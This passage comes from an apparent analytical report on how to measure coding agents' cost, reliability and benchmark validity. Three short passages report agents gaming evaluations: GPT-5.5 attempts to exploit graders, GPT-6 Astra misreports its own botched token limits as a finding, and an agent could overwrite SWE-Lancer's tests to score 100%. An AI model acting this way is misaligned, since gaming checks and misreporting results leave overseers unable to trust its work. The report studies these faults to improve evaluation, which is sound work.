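| 200 steps | 50% | 25% | X |
| 1 hour | 50% | 55% | Y |
| $20 | 40% | 55% | Y |
| 16 million tokens | 55% | 65% | Y |

If X's developer cut its price to $2.50, the two agents would tie at $20 without any change in what either can do. A tester can avoid committing to one unit by recording all four for every run and listing new input, reused input and output tokens separately. Others can then recalculate the cost when prices change. Readers often can't make even a basic comparison. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no cost limit.

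### Agents and people on the same curve

METR's *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a July 2026 note by Tom Cunningham, describes what a tester can learn from plotting an agent's score and a person's score against spending. Suppose an engineer and an agent each work on moving an invoicing program to a new database, and a grader scores their work out of 100. The engineer earns 10 points for every $500 of work. The agent's score reaches 20 after $50, 40 after $200 and 50 after $1,000, then stops rising.

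| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | The agent's score for $200 | 40 points |
| Score at the plateau | The agent's score when more money stops helping | 50 points |
| Cost of a fixed score | What the agent needs for 40 points | $200 |
| Human-equivalent expenditure | What an engineer needs to match the agent's $200 score | $2,000 |
| Relative cost | The engineer's cost of 40 points divided by the agent's | 10 |
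| Expenditure horizon | The largest equal budget at which the agent does at least as well | $2,500 |
| Expenditure saving | The largest gap between the two costs of the same score | $1,800 |

The agent reaches 40 points for a tenth of what the engineer costs, but it can't reach 60 at any budget. It saves the most money at a budget of $200. Beyond that, additional points cost less from the engineer, who should take over, assuming the agent's partial work is usable.

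The tokens, time or money needed to reach a fixed score are also useful for comparing agents. *FC-SWE* (2026), which tests a training method on 500 software tasks, reports that the original model needed 8.22 million tokens per task to solve half of them, while the trained model needed 3.15 million. These totals include repeated attempts up to the first success.

METR (2026) tested the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR put the human cost of each 1% improvement at very roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and a model's estimates. After runs costing more than $10,000, the agents' horizons were between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs.

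In most of these runs, experiments on rented chips made up about 70% to 90% of the cost, so a token budget would have missed most of the spending. The same could happen in a long coding session that repeatedly runs a large test suite or trains a model, so METR recommends including every cost of the work.

### Agents at a few percent of human cost

For tasks near a leading model's 50% time horizon, successful runs in METR's data typically cost about 3% of what the human time would. In MirrorCode's gotree result, the agent cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take a person 2 to 17 weeks, or $8,000 to $68,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, so the agent cost 0.4% to 3% as much. If these figures applied to ordinary projects, price would hardly limit the use of agents.

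Ord reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). Using a METR chart of time horizon against budget, Ord divided the budget a model needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and the latter figure equals the human rate in the chart.

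But the budget in that calculation is a cap that also has to cover tasks much longer than two hours, so dividing it by two overstates the cost of a typical two-hour task. GPT-5's median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29. Ord also cautions that METR had only estimated the token prices for OpenAI's models. The higher figure is still relevant to a tester, who has to set the limit before knowing which tasks will be expensive.

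The 3% figure leaves out several other costs, including the cost of failed runs. METR's note describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. Failed attempts also tend to be longer. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of 27 models on tool-use tasks, reports that for the median model, failed runs took about twice as many rounds as successful ones.

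Somebody also has to review and repair the work. Suppose a job would take an engineer 10 hours and cost $1,000. A successful agent run costs $30 and a failed one costs $60, and the two are equally likely. Reviewing a run takes an hour. Successful work needs repairs that take a third as long as the original job, about the ratio METR found for four small submissions in 2025. If a run fails, the engineer does the whole job.

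| Average cost per job | |
|---|---|
| Agent runs | $45 |
| Review | $100 |
| Repairs, needed half the time | $167 |
| Engineer does the job, half the time | $500 |
| Total | $812 |

The company saves 19%, not 97%. The average job would cost $90 if reliable tests could check the work for free, successful code needed no repairs and every retry had the same 50% chance of success. Most of the difference between $90 and $812 comes from how easily the company can check the work and whether another attempt is likely to help. A port with a complete test suite may cost close to $90, while a new product without one may cost closer to $812.

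The estimate of human cost may also be too high. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a small set of issues. If a company would otherwise give the job to an employee who knows the code and earns the same hourly rate as the contractors, the agent would cost 15% to 54% as much as the employee, rather than 3%, even before counting failures and review.

### Stopping early and running out

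A higher limit makes no difference to an agent that stops before reaching it. PostTrainBench gives agents 10 hours to train a given language model further. joelbkr reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Codex models stopped after about 2 to 4 hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests without feedback, 92% of SWE-bench Pro runs ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, and 8% because it ran out of tokens. A flat curve may mean that the agent has stopped trying new approaches. An outer loop like the one in LoopsBench can help by making such an agent continue.

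Other agents continue long after they have stopped making progress. Bai and colleagues compared the SWE-bench Verified problems that all eight of their models solved with those that none solved. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the unsolved problems, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. When a model attempted the same problem four times, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, models more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

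When an agent reaches the limit, the tester has to decide what to do with its unfinished work. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) describes the common practice of running the tests on whatever code exists when the agent terminates. This makes sense for a deployment benchmark, because a buyer whose budget runs out also keeps the files. But an agent halfway through replacing a database may leave a program that fails every test, even if it worked an hour earlier.

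METR recommends telling agents and people both their budget and the scoring rule, because someone with a week plans differently from someone with a day. An agent that knows the limit can make sure it has a working version in time. But a tester can then no longer treat the first hour of a 10-hour run as a fair one-hour attempt, and may have to pay for separate runs at each budget.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats running out of tokens on a reasoning question as a third outcome, separate from a right or wrong answer. A coding benchmark could record the same distinction without changing its scores. If 30 of 100 runs pass, 45 finish and fail, and 25 reach the limit with failing code, the score is 30%. A larger budget could raise it to 55% at most, if the other runs ended as before. If only two runs had reached the limit, a larger budget could add at most two points, and the tester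 should look instead at why the other failing agents stopped.

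## Harness effects, chance and the cost of repetition

Two agents with equally good models can get different scores on the same tasks with the same budget. One may have a better harness, a machine with more memory, or better luck. Before attributing a gap in scores to the models, a tester has to know how large a gap each of these other factors can produce.

### Shared and vendor harnesses

A tester can run every model in one shared harness, as FrontierSWE does, or run each model in the harness its developer sells. A shared harness keeps the tools and prompts constant, so it isolates the model better. But it may handicap some models, because developers can train a model on sessions in their own harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which models trained this way scored as much as 29 percentage points lower when moved to another harness. Using each developer's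 own harness avoids this handicap and tests the product people use, but a higher score may then come from better tools.

In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues ran four models, each in its developer's own harness and in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5's median run used 4.8 million tokens in Codex CLI and 0.4 million in Terminus 2. For Claude Opus 4.7, the median was 21.9 million in Claude Code and 4.4 million in Terminus 2. Of the failed GPT-5.5 runs that the researchers classified, 57% in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex CLI involved an attempt to exploit the grader. The choice of harness would therefore change a tester's view of how much GPT-5.5 costs to run and how inclined it is to cheat.

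Pass rates vary with the harness too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same model scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, according to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026). When Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on LoopsBench in six harnesses, it solved between 7.1% and 18.8% of the tasks.

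Most such comparisons use one run per task, so some of the variation may be chance. To measure this, Liu and Han ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the tests unchanged. On the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks rated as taking a person at least an hour, repeating a test unchanged typically switched 13% of the results between pass and fail. Changing the harness also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%.

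No harness was best for every model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of tasks, apparently in part because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 harder tasks. So a tester can't correct for a harness's effect by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

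Harnesses may matter more in long sessions than these results suggest. mini-SWE-agent doesn't compact its history, so a run ends when the history outgrows the context window. It was also the weakest harness on LoopsBench, where GPT-5.4 solved 8 of the 112 tasks with mini-SWE-agent and 21 with Codex. If chance alone flipped 13% of the results, about 15 tasks would change, and nearly all of them would have to favor Codex to produce a gap of 13, which would hardly ever happen. Codex and Claude Code differed by only one task, which is no evidence that either is better.

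METR faced the same problem in January 2026, when it replaced Vivaria, its own evaluation software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. It ran five models on its old tasks in both. The 50% time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. When METR compared scores task by task, it found significant differences only for o3 and GPT-4o, which both did better in Vivaria, so even a change of a third, like Sonnet 4.5's, may be noise. On the new task set, o3's horizon was nearly the same in both, at 116 and 119 minutes.

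### Switching sub-agents on and off

A harness's settings can also change the result, so naming the harness isn't enough. Several harnesses now let the main agent split a job among sub-agents that work in parallel. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks with this feature on and off, for a total of 2,124 runs.

Sub-agents roughly tripled Claude Code's score on LoopsBench but hurt it badly on short tasks. With Claude Opus 5, its pass rate on a sample of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks fell from 83% without sub-agents to 59% with them. It solved 29 tasks only without sub-agents and 5 only with them, a split far too uneven to be chance. On LoopsBench, it solved 2 of 28 tasks without sub-agents and 6 with them. That gain is much less certain because only four results changed, and if sub-agents made no difference, all four would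 still change in the same direction one time in eight.

Codex scored 71% on SWE-bench Verified both with and without sub-agents, but each setting solved nine tasks that the other missed. Liu and Han saw roughly as much change when they reran an unchanged setup. Across all the tasks, sub-agents multiplied token use by 1.4 to 3.3, and the average run took longer in all three harnesses.

The effect of sub-agents also depends on the time limit. In one task, Kimi Code had to rebuild a tool for processing biological sequences and divided the tool's commands among 20 sub-agents. The main agent planned around a two-hour timeout, but the run had a 40-minute limit. It was still waiting for the sub-agents when time ran out, so it never combined or tested their work, and the program passed only 92 of 440 tests. With a longer limit, the same setting might have done much better.

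### Hardware and container limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares runs of the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six levels of computing resources. At the strictest level, the system shut down any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Without a cap, the error rate fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher.

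Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Above that level, the extra resources helped the agent solve more tasks. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, this crashes the container before the agent has written any code, while a model that writes the calculation itself can still succeed. The limit therefore affects both which agents do well and how many tasks they solve.

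The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of any gap below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method, with limits set high enough not to affect the scores and eight hours allowed for every task.

Long projects probably need more care, because building a large program or running several servers uses more memory than fixing a bug. Desai and colleagues examined 746 failed SWE-Marathon runs and found that 141 had crashed before the agent took its first step. It's fair to repeat those runs, since the agent didn't cause the failure. A crash six hours into a run is harder to judge, because the agent may have started the process that used up the memory.

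Repairing faulty tasks can raise scores even more, but seems to have little effect on rankings. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order stayed almost the same. A tester therefore can't compare an agent's score from before the repairs with another agent's score from after them, but can still get some idea of which agent is better from two old scores.

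### The standard error of a small benchmark

Suppose an agent makes five runs on each of 20 tasks, as in SWE-Marathon, and passes 26 of the 100 runs. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the agent's true success rate because of chance. If the runs were all independent, it would be:

√(0.26 × 0.74 / 100) = 0.044, or 4.4 points

Desai and colleagues calculate their error bars this way. But runs of the same task tend to have the same result, so five runs of one task say less about the agent than one run on each of five tasks. The within-task correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always have the same result. For a pass rate p on T tasks with k runs each, the standard error is:

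SE = √( p(1 − p)/T × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) )

With ρ = 0.7, the standard error in the example is 8.6 points, almost twice the simple figure. The 100 runs then provide about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the 95% range for the agent's true success rate widens from 17–35% to 9–43%.

The split that METR found for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon (a third always passed, a third never, a third mixed) suggests that 0.7 is a reasonable value. If GPT-5 passed the mixed tasks half the time, its overall pass rate would be 50%. The correlation is the variance of the success rates across tasks divided by p(1 − p):

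ρ = (⅓ × 0.5² + ⅓ × 0.5² + ⅓ × 0²) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67

The true value may be somewhat lower. METR makes six runs per task, and an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task would pass all six about half the time, so some of the "always" tasks may not be certain successes. The correlation seems to be higher on LoopsBench, where Claude Opus 4.7 solved 28 of the 112 tasks with one attempt each and only 30 when allowed three.

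The standard error of 8.6 points applies to estimates of how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. It falls to 2.4 points for predictions of the agent's score on the same 20 tasks, because differences between tasks can then be ignored.

The uncertainty in a comparison of two agents depends on whether the same tasks are hard for both. Suppose both have a true success rate of about 26%. The standard error of the gap between their scores would be 12 points if their results on each task were unrelated, but about 6 points if their success rates across tasks had a correlation of 0.8, because an unusually hard set of tasks would then lower both scores. A gap of 5 points would be unconvincing because it is smaller than either standard error.

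Scores vary noticeably between runs even on much larger benchmarks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting that should remove most of the randomness from a model's output. With 20 tasks instead of 500, that standard deviation would be five times as large, or more than 7.5 points for one run per task.

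A significance test on a single pair of runs can also mislead. In one of Liu and Han's reruns, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode on 445 tasks, a statistically significant difference. The two had scored almost the same in the first run, and the difference was no longer significant when both runs were combined. They calculate that a test on 445 tasks detects a true difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. On 45 tasks, it would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

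### Success at least once and success every time

An average pass rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Two other measures do. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Here are three invented agents that each pass half their runs:

| Agent's success on the tasks | Average | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
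| Always passes a third, never passes a third, 50% chance on the rest | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| Always passes half, never passes the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A company that upgrades its customers' databases would want a high pass^5, because every upgrade has to work. The company could learn which upgrades the third agent can do and assign it only those. The first agent might fail at any upgrade, so the company would have to check each one.

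An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a system should look at pass@5, because an attacker can often try again and may need only one success. For the first agent, the 50% average would greatly understate the danger. Pass@5 is also the right measure for a programmer whose tests can reliably pick out a good version.

Some benchmarks already measure consistency across repeated runs. According to Epoch AI, FrontierSWE reports the average, best and worst of five runs. Terminal-Bench treats a task as saturated only when all the latest models solve it five times out of five.

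Measuring consistency requires running the same task repeatedly. Five runs of a task give only one observation of whether all five succeed, so an estimate of pass^5 from 20 tasks will be rough.

### What greater precision costs

According to Li and colleagues' sub-agent study, one full pass through LoopsBench can cost $11,354, or about $101 per task, so they ran only a quarter of the tasks. Desai and colleagues put a full set of SWE-Marathon runs at tens of thousands of dollars. Staff time adds to the cost. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks and people have to check suspicious runs.

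Suppose an agent solves 25% of LoopsBench and the within-task correlation is 0.7. The tester could buy more precision in two ways:

| Plan | Runs | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 tasks, one run each | 112 | $11,354 | 4.1 points |
| 112 tasks, four runs each | 448 | $45,416 | 3.6 points |
| 448 tasks, one run each | 448 | $45,416 | 2.0 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks and adds about $34,000 to the cost of testing each agent. Spending the same money on repeated runs would reduce the error by only an eighth. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 3.4 points, because repetition removes the chance variation within each task but not the uncertainty about how the agent would perform on tasks outside the benchmark. If the correlation on LoopsBench is above 0.7, as the results for Opus 4.7 suggest, repeated runs would help even less.

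SWE-Marathon's 100 runs per agent would also give a more precise score if they covered 100 tasks once each. In the earlier example, the standard error would fall from 8.6 to 4.4 points.

New tasks are expensive to write, however. Maintainers spent at least 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. At 40 hours each and an assumed $100 an hour, the 336 extra tasks would cost $1.34 million, about as much as the extra runs would cost for 40 agents. But the designer pays for the tasks only once, and they remain useful until models have solved or memorised them.

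## Evidence from sessions in actual use

Developers run coding agents on real projects every day, and the harness usually saves a log of each session. These logs cost little to collect, and nobody has to invent the tasks. They could replace an expensive benchmark if they showed how well different agents do the same work. Otherwise, they may at least show where benchmarks differ from normal use.

### Short requests and long pauses

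*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) analyses 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions, containing about 350,000 model steps and 430,000 tool calls. A step is one call to the model plus any tool calls it makes. The sessions come from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, describe the data as their own day-to-day use, mainly for building and evaluating research systems. Programmers at a bank or a games studio may well work differently.

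In this data, a session is one saved conversation, so a project can span several sessions. A request is a task the user sets within a session.

| | Median | Average | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per session | 1 | 9.2 | 18 | 137 |
| Tool calls per session | 25 | 101 | 176 | 1,438 |
| Time to complete a request | 38 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 44 minutes |
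| Duration of a session | 5 minutes | 8.2 hours | 5.9 hours | 207 hours |
| Cost of a session | $0.61 | $9.70 | $13.40 | $178 |

The average duration is longer than the 90th percentile because a few sessions stayed open for days. Waiting for the user took up 92% of all session time, which presumably includes hours when some users were asleep. If each pause is capped at an hour, the share is still 64%. The model and its tools ran for only about 40 minutes in an average session.

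Long benchmarks are very different from the recorded sessions. SWE-Marathon gives the agent hours for a single job, and its median run takes 2,347 steps. At least 98% of the recorded sessions had fewer steps, if both studies count them the same way. StaminaBench, with 100 change requests, is closer to the longest real sessions, but it sends the requests without pauses.

Pauses can make the same work more expensive. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for cached history, but they delete the cache after a while. The model could reuse 97.5% of its input after a tool call, but 84.4% after a user message. An uninterrupted benchmark run would therefore tend to understate the cost of a session in which the user stops to read the code.

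Only 9.7% of sessions involved compaction, so most never tested the harness's long-term memory. The longest sessions still matter because of their cost. The most expensive 1% of sessions cost at least $178 each and made up at least 18% of all spending.

The agents also sometimes needed to ask users questions. Claude Code's question tool accounts for about 0.6% of its tool calls, or roughly three questions for every ten sessions. An agent in a typical benchmark has nobody to ask, though it may also have less need to. Cognition quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose instructions even include the speed-up required to pass the hidden tests, whereas real requests are often informal and omit many details.

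The public version of TraceLab can't show how often people had to correct an agent. Zhu and colleagues removed the message text to protect privacy, so a second request might be a correction of the agent's work or an unrelated job. The data also doesn't record whether the code worked.

Long benchmarks may still be needed even though these requests were short. Developers may have split up their work because they expected agents to fail at anything larger. The data also ends in June 2026, and people may give newer models longer jobs.

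### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates success as well as activity for tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

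These figures are estimates. In an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it used an AI agent to classify task outcomes, left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and sorted the rest by the estimated time a person would need. The November figures use an updated method.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make agents look better than they are, because agents tend to do worse on work that is hard to check. Judging whether an experiment was well designed, for example, is harder than checking whether a crashed program runs again.

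The rule about human help could have the opposite effect. A researcher may step in because the agent is stuck, but also because they are impatient or have changed their mind. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Some of those agents might have finished without help. Including all the assisted successes would more than double the success rate for such tasks, compared with counting only the unaided ones.

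Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. A company whose engineers mostly write that kind of code would learn little from an average success rate across all research tasks.

### How delegation changes a success rate

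Researchers are more likely to delegate tasks they expect the agent to finish, and that expectation changes as they gain experience and as models improve. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

In principle, the whole rise could come from better delegation. Suppose an agent completes 60% of routine tasks and 15% of difficult ones, and never improves. If routine tasks make up 18% of the work in March and 69% in October, its overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%.

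A change in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. Suppose the agent's success rate rises by 20 points on both kinds of task, to 80% and 35%, and the researchers respond by giving it harder work, so that the share of routine tasks falls from 50% to 10%. The overall success rate then rises only from 37.5% to 39.5%.

The September report gives some support to the second possibility, because OpenAI's researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks over time. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a human corrects for part of this shift, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. The agents very probably improved, given how quickly benchmark scores rose over the same months, but the two percentages alone don't show by how much.

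An analyst could calculate October's success rate for each kind of work, then weight each rate by that kind of work's share in March. That would correct for a shift from writing code to monitoring. It wouldn't help if researchers had learned to pick the easier monitoring tasks.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Giving every agent the same tasks removes the selection problem. Epoch AI did this with jobs its own staff do regularly, including planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judge each model by the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee, and the model's score is the share of those criteria it meets. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task.

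In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of their work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for the tested models so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

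One explanation is that an overall index averages out differences between kinds of work. Lee compares GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A narrower index isn't always a better guide, though, since the two models had the same average on Epoch AI's own tasks.

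Epoch AI's work is also only one kind of real work, and much of it isn't programming. The consultancy SemiAnalysis built a different test, GDPx, from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Both tests are meant to reflect realistic work, but they favour different models.

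The average score also doesn't measure the share of Epoch AI's work that a model could take over. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models can do, the average can stay low while models take over more of the work.

### METR's productivity trials

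METR ran a randomised experiment to measure how AI affects real work. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. The developers then recorded how long each task took. Because the assignment was random, the tasks done with AI should on average be as hard as those done without it.

The first trial used data from February to June 2025. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They believed that AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*), so their impressions were a poor substitute for measurement. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much.

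METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February, in the same update that described the cut in developers' pay:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals are consistent with no effect. Bowley objects to posts that present the 18% as a new finding about productivity, because METR considers the data unreliable.

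The main difficulty was that some developers stayed out of the trial because they refused to work without AI, and they were probably the ones who expected to gain most from using it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

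Leaving out a few such tasks can hide much of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each without AI and 9 hours with it, plus one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI saves 10% of the time on the first nine tasks, but about 25% on all ten, cutting the total from 110 hours to 83. Randomisation can't fix this, because the tenth task never enters the trial.

Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how many hours a task took. Quality also sometimes differed between tasks done with and without AI. A task finished quickly with AI may need more repairs later, and maintainers rejected many agent-written patches that had passed the tests.

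METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. In its progress report for the same winter, METR wrote that the data suggests recent models speed developers up, but that the trial method is now unreliable. Both can be true because the direction of the bias is clearer than its size.

METR is considering giving all developers the same fixed tasks. That would stop developers from withholding tasks, but it would again raise the question of whether the tasks resemble their own work. Another option is to randomise by person, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing, but METR expects this to make recruitment even more selective. Both trials measured developers' speed with and without AI, and neither was designed to rank agents.

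### Trends, but not fair comparisons

Usage data is good evidence of how long people let agents work, how closely they supervise them and how both change over time. People at OpenAI, for instance, increasingly supervise several agents at once. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two thirds of the company's researchers had at least four agents running at their daily peak, on average. A benchmark that scores a single agent doesn't measure how well a person can manage several.

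Epoch AI studied the public code of OpenAI's Codex by having three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing share of days with contributions, one person's changes would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours by these estimates. This is hard to explain without help from AI, unless the person merged several days' work at once. But the data covers only merged changes, so it leaves out an agent's failed attempts.

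Performance figures from two companies may measure different things. The Rundown AI contrasts OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026. Anthropic defines "leading" as completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and its estimate weights tasks by human working time. OpenAI's 46% is the share of delegated tasks its agents completed successfully without help, so the two percentages can't show whose agents are better.

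TraceLab avoids some of these differences because Zhu and colleagues processed the logs of both harnesses in the same way. An average Codex session took 136 steps and cost about $11, compared with 52 steps and $8.50 for Claude Code. These averages don't establish that Codex is less efficient, because only 16 of the 43 developers used both, and even those 16 may have used Codex for their longer jobs.

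## A design for a usable benchmark

Usage data can't rank agents fairly, so buyers and evaluators still need a fixed set of tasks. The design of that set depends on how people will use the score.

### Three decisions, three measurements

A company choosing an agent, a forecaster tracking progress and a government institute judging danger need different things from a benchmark:

| | Choosing a product | Tracking capability | Judging risk |
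|---|---|---|---|
| Success means | A maintainer would accept the work | The program passes the same kind of hidden tests every year | At least one attempt achieves the harmful result |
| Budget | What the buyer would spend | Enough for the score to level off | What a determined attacker could afford |
| Harness | The developer's own | One shared harness | The strongest available |
| Main number | Pass rate and cost per accepted job | Pass rate by task length | Pass@k |

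Draft voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced in January 2026, also begins with defining the objective, then covers running the test and reporting the results.

One set of runs can partly serve several purposes, since five runs per task give both an average and a pass@5. But a single run can't use both the developer's harness and a shared one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends testing every model with one locked harness, or each model with each of several harnesses, to find out whether good results come from the model or the harness. The design here is for a company choosing a product, so it uses each developer's own harness.

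### Defining the population and admitting tasks

METR learned from its January 2026 update that a tester should define the population of tasks before collecting any. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and the growth rate shifted. METR attributes the shift to new tasks of slightly different difficulty, a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria.

The benchmark could sample from changes to business web software that would take one engineer 2 to 200 hours. The designer would ask 20 companies for their completed jobs from the past two years and draw a random sample from each range of job lengths. Many sampled jobs would be impossible to turn into tasks, perhaps because success depended on a customer's taste. The designer should publish how many jobs they dropped and why, so that buyers can see which kinds of work are missing. They should not drop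 a job because it is easy for agents, since the score would then understate what agents can do on ordinary work.

Each candidate then has to pass some checks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a three-part checklist. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill in question. Outcome validity means the grader accepts a run if and only if the agent completed the task. The third part covers reporting. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

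Some of these faults were large. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, and for those the grader checks only that the agent changed nothing. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% and beat one built on GPT-4o. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100%. OSWorld relied on live websites, and when those changed, 13 of its 46 browser tasks broke.

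SWE-Marathon's three admission tests would catch most of these. Desai and colleagues require specificity (the instructions and the grader agree on what counts as finished), solvability (the reference solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails) and integrity (no shortcut leads to a pass). The do-nothing agent costs almost nothing to run and would have exposed τ-bench's fault immediately. Specificity is the hardest to establish because the person who wrote the instructions usually wrote the tests too. The engineers hired to measure how long tasks take people can help check it. If three of them solve a task independently and the grader rejects a solution that works, the grader is probably wrong.

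Graders written for the task also seem much more reliable than tests taken from an old pull request. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a model judge disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from task-specific graders and 32.4% of those from pull-request tests. Some of the disagreements may have been the judge's errors, but those are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Sixty tasks in three lengths

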